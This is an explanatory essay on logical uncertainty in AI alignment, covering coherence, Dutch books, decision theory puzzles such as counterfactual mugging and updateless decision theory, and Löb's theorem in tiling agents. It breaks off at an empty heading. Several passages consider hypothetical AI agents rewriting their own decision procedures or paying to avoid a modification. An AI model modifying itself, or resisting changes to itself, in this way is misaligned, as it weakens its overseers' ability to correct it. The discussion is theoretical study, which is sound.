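# Why logical uncertainty matters for AI alignment

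## Uncertainty about facts that could be calculated

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Someone who has read a computer program line by line may still not know what it will print, because tracing the steps would take too long. Similarly, the definition of π determines all its digits, but most people would give a 50% chance that a digit far into its decimal expansion is odd. Statisticians and philosophers have worried since at least 1950 that probability theory doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty.

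AI alignment researchers took up the problem much later, and they disagree about how much it matters for their work. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Some researchers think that building such a system safely requires a theory of how a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, should hold beliefs about things it has not worked out. Others expect training to solve the problem.

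### The ball and the box

Soares and Fallenstein explain the idea with a box that has one chute where a ball enters and two where it can leave. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption that sends the ball to one exit or the other. An observer who does not know which machine is in the box has empirical uncertainty, and can reduce it by opening the lid. Even an observer with the complete blueprint may not know which exit the ball will take, because the machine is too complicated for them to work it out.

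*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) compares an unseen coin toss with the 87,653rd digit of π. Finding out how the coin landed requires an observation, but calculation alone can settle whether the digit is even. Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may be unsure of both the strength of the steel and the result of a calculation that nobody has run yet.

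### Why probability theory leaves no room for it

Standard probability theory works well for the observer without a blueprint but offers almost no help to the observer who has one. The reason involves formal proofs. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact symbolic language, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, so that a computer can check the whole proof. The usual axioms for whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic. They describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if a property holds for zero, and passes from every number to the next, then it holds for all numbers. This simple language can express a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the machine in the box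 drops the ball into a particular chute.

Formal proofs can also be extremely long. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

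A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the logical relations between the statements it covers. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, spells this out in three conditions, where ⊤ stands for a trivially true statement:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

These conditions require a coherent reasoner to be certain of every theorem before it has proved any of them, an assumption called logical omniscience. Given the axioms, any statement that has a proof, however long, is equivalent to ⊤, since both hold in every case the axioms allow, so the second condition gives it probability 1. When φ is ⊤, the third condition makes the probabilities of ψ and its negation add up to 1, so anything the axioms refute has probability 0.

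Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result using the digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A statement cannot be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Coherence permits doubt about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but claims about the digits of π are not among them, because a long enough calculation settles each one.

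Learning from evidence meets the same obstacle. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule, gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, nobody can assign it a value without knowing what the hypothesis implies. If H says that a certain machine is in the box and E says that the ball came out on the left, the likelihood depends on where that machine sends the ball, and the observer with the blueprint cannot work that out.

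The theory also misses learning by thinking. David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, gives an example in a comment below Yuan's essay. Someone derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area, but should still become more confident in the formula. Say there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this check anyway. Bayes' theorem then puts the probability that the formula is right at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. This calculation only makes sense for someone who could be unsure beforehand whether the formula would pass, and a logically omniscient reasoner is never unsure of that.

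Assigning a probability of 50% to each parity of an unknown remote digit can lead to absurd conclusions, as the Alignment Forum entry shows. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic a falsehood implies anything, including that the person betting on the digit will win $1 billion. With half the probability on the falsehood, the bet seems to be worth $500 million. A reasoner therefore needs a limit on which consequences it may draw from a statement that might turn out to be impossible, and the ordinary axioms contain no such limit.

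### What a bounded reasoner can still get right

People give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Yuan mentions that before any test of divisibility, the chance that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100, even though N is either prime or not. The figure is a good one because it is calibrated, meaning that among the statements to which a reasoner gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for a long run of remote digits is calibrated if a tenth of them are sevens. Each of those 10% estimates still violates the probability axioms, because the coherent probability of each claim is 0 or 1.

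Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because it concerns long runs of statements and ignores how any two of them are related. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two claims about a program, that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on the same input. A reasoner can see without running the program that the claims cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. A reasoner can realistically aim to respect the relations it has noticed, but those it has not noticed are a problem.

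Suppose a reasoner prices φ at 0.30 and ψ at 0.60. It will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true for 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if ψ is true for 60 cents. A long proof, unknown to the reasoner, shows that φ and ψ are equivalent. Whoever finds the proof can buy a φ ticket from the reasoner for 30 cents and sell it a ψ ticket for 60 cents. If both statements are true, the dollar from the φ ticket covers the dollar owed on the ψ ticket. If both are false, neither ticket pays, so the finder keeps the 30-cent difference either way.

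Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms of probability by arguing that a reasoner who obeys them can't be caught in a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A bounded reasoner can't fully obey them, because it would have to find every proof that links any two statements to which it has assigned probabilities. Some of those proofs are too long for it to find in the time it has, and no algorithm can decide, for every pair of arithmetical statements, whether a proof of their equivalence exists. Once the reasoner learns that two statements are equivalent, it can give them the same probability, but it has no general protection against a bettor who has thought for longer. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, provides a weaker guarantee, that no efficient betting strategy with bounded losses can profit without limit from the reasoner's changing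 probabilities.

I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950 and suggested a looser form of coherence for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage raised it again in 1967. That same year, Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* proposed relaxing the axioms so that an implication constrains a reasoner's probabilities only after the reasoner has proved it. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Haim Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004, and Soares and Fallenstein cite that work for the observation that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

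Hacking's essay opens with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest total. Say a correct guess pays $10 and computing the digit costs $50. A guess with a 10% chance of success is worth $1, while computing the digit and collecting the prize loses $40, so the sensible choice is to guess. But the axioms don't allow the 10% probability used here, so obeying them strictly would require the person to know the digit, and therefore to compute it at a loss.

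### A live case: P versus NP

Mathematicians routinely hold beliefs of this kind, and one example concerns P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. It asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer does at once. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible set of 300. "P ≠ NP" is the claim that no efficient method exists for this problem or for thousands of others equivalent to it.

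The question is directly relevant to the two prices above. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) explains that if P equalled NP, one could in theory efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. We could then resolve much of our logical uncertainty, at least if the algorithm were fast enough to use.

Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how close a proof is. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "for the first time ever" that one was not far off. Eight days later, Fortnow repeated that he has long expected not to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

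Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) recounts how AI systems had just proved several statements that no fast method exists for a particular problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. OpenAI had then proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices, a kind of result that Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP itself. A proof of P ≠ NP, which remains unproved, must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and Fortnow sees no good approach to doing that.

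Both of them know the definitions, and the accepted axioms of mathematics already determine the answer unless they leave the question open, so neither is waiting for an experiment. A logically omniscient reasoner would not need the VP ≠ VNP proofs as evidence, but Aaronson sensibly treats them as evidence. It is harder to say how much they should change anyone's confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues raised the same kind of question in 2016, asking how much a theorem on gaps between primes should change confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and probability theory gave no way to answer it.

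The forecasts also involve ordinary empirical uncertainty about what AI laboratories will do next. Fortnow admits to having failed to imagine, in 2022, that AI models would be finding proofs on their own within five years. That is some reason to discount the prediction about dates, but little reason to doubt that P ≠ NP.

### Where alignment comes in

An AI system that works out the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, is in the same position as the observer with the blueprint. Neither side of the alignment dispute denies this, but they disagree about whether people need a theory of such reasoning before they can trust a very capable system that does it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, argued in its 2014 agenda that such a theory is needed.

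There are four main arguments for developing a theory of logical uncertainty. First, an agent comparing its options has to judge what would follow if its own fixed program chose something it will not in fact choose, and important decisions may depend on mathematical facts it cannot yet calculate. Second, an agent that builds a more capable agent cannot work out beforehand everything the new one will do, so it needs some other reason to trust it. Third, an agent needs a prior over computations, meaning the probabilities it gives to the outputs of programs before it has run or analysed them, and a poorly chosen prior may lead to serious errors. Fourth, an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to predict itself, and the prediction can change what it does. Sceptics reply that a system trained to be competent will learn to handle all this in the process, as human mathematicians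 did without any agreed theory. They can point to the general-purpose OpenAI model that, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), solved about a tenth of some 4,000 open problems with roughly three hours of computing on each. Soares and Fallenstein themselves concede that application has often come before theory, but they argue that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

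## Decisions that depend on unknown mathematical facts, from 2009

The first argument for a theory of logical uncertainty comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent that runs a fixed, deterministic program produces exactly one output in a given situation, so all but one of the options it compares are mathematically impossible.

### Playing against an exact copy

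In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a version in which both players run the same deterministic program and know it. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent judges an action by its effects. The agent's choice has no physical effect on the copy's choice, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability p that the copy cooperates for both options. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

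Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation includes outcomes that cannot happen. Two runs of the same program cannot give different outputs, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. An agent that takes this into account compares "my program outputs cooperate", worth 2, with "my program outputs defect", worth 1, and cooperates.

Many decision theorists still think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, because defecting gives the agent a better result whatever the copy does. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decades of debate between causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, have produced no consensus.

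The argument also applies to opponents that are not exact copies, as long as they are likely enough to make the same choice as the agent. If the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system's own programmers could be such an opponent, since they know its inner workings and might predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Cooperating would then be worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

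They also describe a blackmailer who has the source code of a stock-trading AI and can use it to predict what the AI will do. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident of getting the money. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that was sure to refuse would never have faced the demand. A causal agent could therefore have exactly the goals its designers wanted and still lose heavily because of how it compares its options.

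### What a logical counterfactual has to supply

If the program outputs "defect", the statement "my program outputs cooperate" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false. A logical counterfactual is the supposition that a fixed program outputs something other than what it does, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify what else changes under that supposition. The copy's output should change too, but presumably not the payoffs or the arithmetic the agent uses to compare them. Classical logic can't make this distinction, because in classical logic a false statement implies every statement.

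It is unclear what counts as a copy. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, and one that does the same thing only 98% of the time.

Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability to judge how good the outcomes are likely to be, given that the agent takes a particular action. This fails for an agent that understands its own program well enough to be certain it will defect, because "cooperate" then has probability 0, and a probability conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action creates a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had corrupted its hardware. Conditional on the best action, the agent is damaged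 and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best action can look worse than the poor one. Agents that rely on proofs about their own output have other problems, such as the five-and-ten problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. A causal reasoner imagines changing the point in the diagram that stands for its physical action, and follows the arrows outwards from there. A functional reasoner instead changes the point that stands for the output of its decision procedure, D. Arrows run from D to the agent's own action and also to the copy's action, or to a predictor's forecast. The agent picks the action a that maximises

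E[V | do(D = a)]

where V is the value of the outcome, and "do" means setting D by hand and recalculating everything downstream of it.

An agent using the formula cooperates with its copy only because somebody has already drawn the arrow from D to the copy. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They defend the theory by pointing out that we would expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, which is a fair reason to think that some suppositions of this kind make sense. But mathematicians found the link between the theorem and elliptic curves through years of work on that one case, and an AI would need a method that works for arbitrary programs.

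In 2016 an anonymous reviewer questioned whether any of this requires a theory of logical uncertainty. The reviewer, one of twelve whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had asked to assess recent MIRI papers, thought that counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* with the example of the two copies. To reason about them in full generality, an agent must be able to assign probabilities to both "the function I'm computing outputs cooperate" and its negation, even though one of the two is logically impossible. Soares concluded that logical uncertainty seems to be a prerequisite for solid counterfactual reasoning.

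The example partly supports Soares. If both outputs have a probability above zero, the agent can at least condition on each of them. But the cosmic ray case shows that conditioning can still give the wrong answer, so an agent needs more than these probabilities. A year later, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they still had no formal definition of a probability conditional on a false logical sentence.

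*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes logical counterfactuals as not yet well defined, and proposes a way to avoid them. Its agent treats the universe, including itself, as an unknown program. Because the agent is unsure which policy it is running, it can condition on its own action in the ordinary Bayesian way and treat that action as evidence about what similar agents will do. It can then cooperate with them without supposing anything impossible. However, this is a form of evidential decision theory, and the results depend on what the agent would infer from taking an action it considers unlikely.

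### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, introduced what is now called updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai takes the point of view of a decision algorithm, S. It has its own source code and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z, every program that calls S with input X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that call different code that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it.

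The procedure has three steps:

1. The designer gives S a list of programs it cares about, and a utility function U that scores every combination E of ways those programs might run.
2. For each possible output Y, S works out a probability P_Y(E) for each combination E.
3. S returns the output for which the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all E is highest.

The second step is the difficult one because S usually can't trace every program to the end, so it can't be certain what difference its output will make. Dai calls this an open problem and assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which the post does not define, supplies the probabilities. Dai also describes the third step as a placeholder, since maximising expected utility may be the wrong way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

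At no point does S use its observations to rule out possible worlds and then recalculate. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm follows f. The agent finds the best policy without looking at its input. Then it looks, and does what the policy prescribes for that input.

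An updateless agent can still use evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The best policy is to report the share of red among the balls that remain, so if the first ball is red, the agent gives the next one a 4/9 chance of being red, as a Bayesian would. Updateless and ordinary agents choose differently when the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

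### A digit of π as the coin

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in 2009, first with a coin toss. His *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, the 10,000th decimal digit of π. A perfect predictor looks at the digit. If it is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

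Consider an agent that has not yet calculated the digit and gives probability p to its being odd. The policy of paying is worth

10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p)

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. At p = 1/2, paying is worth $4,950. It remains the better policy as long as p is above about 1%.

The digit is 8, so "The 10,000th digit is odd" is false. A logically omniscient reasoner would give it probability 0, which makes the policy of paying worth −$100. The policy is worth $4,950 only to a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 1/2. An agent that calculates the digit and updates will see only that paying loses $100, while an updateless agent pays anyway. Anyone who wants an updateless agent to handle the offer therefore has to explain where the probability of 1/2 comes from, and why the agent should keep using it once it knows the digit.

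The predictor has a similar difficulty. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Running the agent's program won't settle this if the program calculates the digit itself, because it will find that the digit is odd. In Nesov's solution, the predictor finds where the code determines the digit's parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the altered program.

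A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if an odd number were even, because the predictor could alter the code in different ways and get different results. Nesov argued that a remote digit of π has little to do with most of what an agent knows, so changing it affects fairly little else, unlike changing whether 1 is even. The commenter also noted that the problem disappears if the predictor only asks what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, since running the program on that input gives the answer. This version works well for an agent that takes the predictor's word, but an agent that checks will discover that it was misled.

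A participant in a later discussion, under the post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), also suggested that the predictor could look for the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believe the statement whose proof is much shorter. But if the digit is quick to calculate, there is also a short proof that it is odd, and both statements follow from that. Another participant asked why an agent should lose $10,000 for that reason.

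### Bargaining before the facts are in

In March 2012, Dai's *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* extended the puzzle to two agents, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible. A predictor has calculated that the millionth digit of π is odd, and has therefore given the paperclip maximiser control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and confirms that the digit is odd.

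The staple maximiser then asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. At that point, swapping would have given the paperclip maximiser a 1/2 chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 1/2 chance of 10^10, which is ten billion times better. But swapping now would leave it with no paperclips.

Dai did not claim to know the answer. If the staple maximiser is right, agents should honour deals they would have made before learning facts they now know, and it is unclear how far this goes. Dai asks whether they should also pretend not to know the first digit of π, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximiser is wrong, it is hard to see why the two should have agreed to swap beforehand, even though the deal looked good. One participant in the discussion first argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, but ended up not knowing how to think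 about such decisions.

Dai's more realistic case is two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, but they don't yet know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it can serve each of them, so the weights will probably look wrong later. They could instead let the AI settle the terms once it knows more, but by then one of them may have turned out to be in the stronger position and have no reason to share.

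### Paying for the sake of an impossible world

It is natural to think that a coin toss could have gone the other way, but when the outcome depends on a digit of π instead, there was never a possible world in which the agent collected $10,000. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent should keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after it has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4.

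The most careful reply appeared in the comments on Dai's bargaining problem. In it, the agent is writing a successor program that will face the offer about the digit. The agent can't calculate the digit now, but the successor will be able to. The agent only has to decide whether the successor pays if asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that risks $100 to win $10,000 on the parity of an unknown digit. An agent willing to bet on digits of π at all should accept, so it should write a successor that pays, even though the successor will know the digit. The last step is the principle that a good decision theory always does what it would have committed to doing, which implies that the agent should also pay when it faces the offer itself.

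Nesov argued that the successor could wait, calculate the digit, and then decide. But the request for $100 already reveals that the digit is even, so the successor would learn nothing new by waiting. A stronger objection is that the request also reveals that the other world does not exist. With a physical coin, an agent might care equally about both outcomes and learn only which one it is in, whereas with a digit it learns that one of the outcomes never existed. This difference is real, but it doesn't help the agent that has to write the successor before it knows the digit. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent should be bound by what it would have committed to.

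Some defenders of paying consider many such offers, each about a different digit. About half of all digits are odd, so an agent that always pays gains $4,950 per offer on average. Critics replied that this is a different problem, since the original has only one offer. The average also depends on how the predictor picks its digits. If it looks them up first and makes offers only about even ones, it can take $100 from the agent every time. Nesov stipulates that this does not happen, but an AI in the real world would need some evidence that the digit had not been chosen to cheat it.

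*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying is easier to accept as a way of cooperating with one's past self than as a conclusion of decision theory. People who keep promises they would be better off breaking may well see it that way, but this framing won't persuade anyone who feels no obligation to a past self.

Academic philosophers have a similar disagreement about a puzzle with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000 even when they can see both sums, arguing that people disposed to do so end up richer. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grants that such people end up richer but still calls the choice irrational, because anyone looking at the two boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both.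 For Schwarz, the rational choice is the best one in the agent's actual situation, regardless of how well agents of that kind tend to do.

### Would an AI rewrite itself to stop updating?

The theory an AI starts with may matter even if a capable AI would correct it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, points out that both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay in the coin version, though they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. They therefore have an incentive to modify themselves in advance, which the entry describes as inherently risky.

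Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would fix only part of the problem. Suppose it knows that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and both will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so it makes the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it reasons that doing so can't cause the copy to do the same, and it leaves itself as it is.

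The same applies to a blackmailer who obtained the agent's original source code before the agent could change. The agent believes nothing it does now can affect the blackmailer's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse, because it expects to face the demand either way, and refusing would cost it $150 million while paying would cost $100 million.

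An agent that stopped updating would keep whatever uncertainty it had about mathematical facts at that moment, but anything it had already worked out would stay settled. So someone who wants the AI to pay in the π case would have to make it updateless before it calculates the digit. This raises the separate question of which prior over computations it should start with.

Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, don't see this inconsistency over time as a fault. They hold that it can be rational to make a commitment and also rational to want to break it later. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that endorse their own use. The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, and whichever definition designers adopt, they would still have to work out whether their AI will rewrite itself and how it will respond to threats from people who have already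 seen its code.

### Dai's doubts and the cost of not learning

In 2023 Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* suggests that MIRI should have presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of them. Nobody had settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether those definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. The theory also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do.

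Another of Dai's puzzles casts doubt on judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. Suppose nine out of ten agents in a population are updateless, the rest are causal, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once. The updateless agents cooperate, because most of their opponents reason as they do, and with the payoffs used earlier they average 1.8. The causal agents defect and average 2.8.

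Dai also lists commitment races as a problem. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight leaves the other with no good option but to swerve, so each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other will do. Careful thought can also reveal what the other will do, so each may want to commit before thinking very hard, and if both do, they crash. When AI systems can read each other's code, predicting the other is a calculation, and they race to commit before finishing it.

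An agent that fixes its policy early gains bargaining power this way, but its policy will reflect any mistaken beliefs it held at the time. Most knowledge, including mathematical knowledge, is useful, and an agent that refused to act on what it learned would do badly in many ordinary situations. It could try to ignore only the facts that would weaken its position, but it has to think about those facts to identify them, and if its choice depends on what it finds, other agents can exploit that.

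One answer is that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, since it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. That is reassuring if the earlier self had a good idea of what was coming. An AI that based its policy on its designers' current understanding of game theory might meet situations they had never considered. And two updateless agents that started with different beliefs could each have chosen to be aggressive because each thought the other would probably give way.

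## Trusting a more capable successor, from 2011

In the π puzzle, an agent could settle in advance what its successor would do because it knew which offer was coming. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually can't do this for every situation. It wants the successor to find good actions that it could not have found itself, and if it could predict them all, it would already be as capable. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds, such as what the successor is trying to achieve and how it reasons. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, who call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about a more capable agent without being able to predict all its actions is called Vingean reflection.

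People already reason this way about machines. Arbital's wiki article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game.

The standard model of a rational agent cannot describe this kind of trust, because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent can look at a successor's source code and know at once what the successor will do in any situation. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought real AI systems were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but they considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. A proof can show,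 for instance, that a program will sort any list of names alphabetically, without anyone running it on every list.

A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to design one runs into a limit on what a formal system can prove about itself. Yudkowsky pointed out this difficulty in a 2011 talk, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) set it out in detail.

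### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. Since T is consistent, it can't prove G.

T can carry out this short argument itself. If T could also prove that it is consistent, it could conclude that G has no proof. But G states exactly that, so T would have proved G after all. Therefore, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

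One can add the missing statement to T as a new axiom, or add stronger axioms stating that what T proves is true. Logicians call these stronger axioms reflection principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*. The enlarged system can prove that T is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

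If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T gives a consistent system, T*, since otherwise T could have proved φ by contradiction. T* proves "not φ", so from □φ → φ it can infer that T has no proof of φ. That amounts to proving that T* is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem a consistent T* cannot prove its own consistency. So T must prove φ.

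T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Adding an axiom that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves with the new axiom, would make the system inconsistent. It could then prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by Löb's theorem, it could prove that 0 = 1.

### Four generations of agents

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, it would like to argue as follows:

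1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So for every action b that the successor takes, T proves that b is safe.
3. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first two steps by studying the successor's code, but it can't establish the third. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular action only if T also proves that the action is safe. To prove step 3 for all actions, T would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including switching off the cooling in a nuclear reactor. The agent could check the successor's actions one by one, but then it would be doing the successor's work itself.

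The successor follows the same rule as its parent, so anyone who trusts T has the same reason to trust both of them. The argument gives no reason to think the successor is dangerous, but the agent still can't justify what looks like an obviously good decision.

It can, however, approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus axioms which state that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axioms about T1, and T3 adds them about T2. An agent that starts with T3 can begin a line of descendants:

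| Generation | Proof system it uses | Strongest of these systems it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 | T2 |
| 2 | T2 | T1 |
| 3 | T1 | T0 |
| 4 | T0 | none |

Each generation may have faster hardware than the last, but it accepts less mathematics. Unlike the third generation, the fourth can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can't approve a fifth that uses Peano arithmetic. The line ends there unless the fifth uses a weaker theory. Starting with T1000 would allow many more generations, but each would still have to accept less than its parent.

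### Approximate self-knowledge

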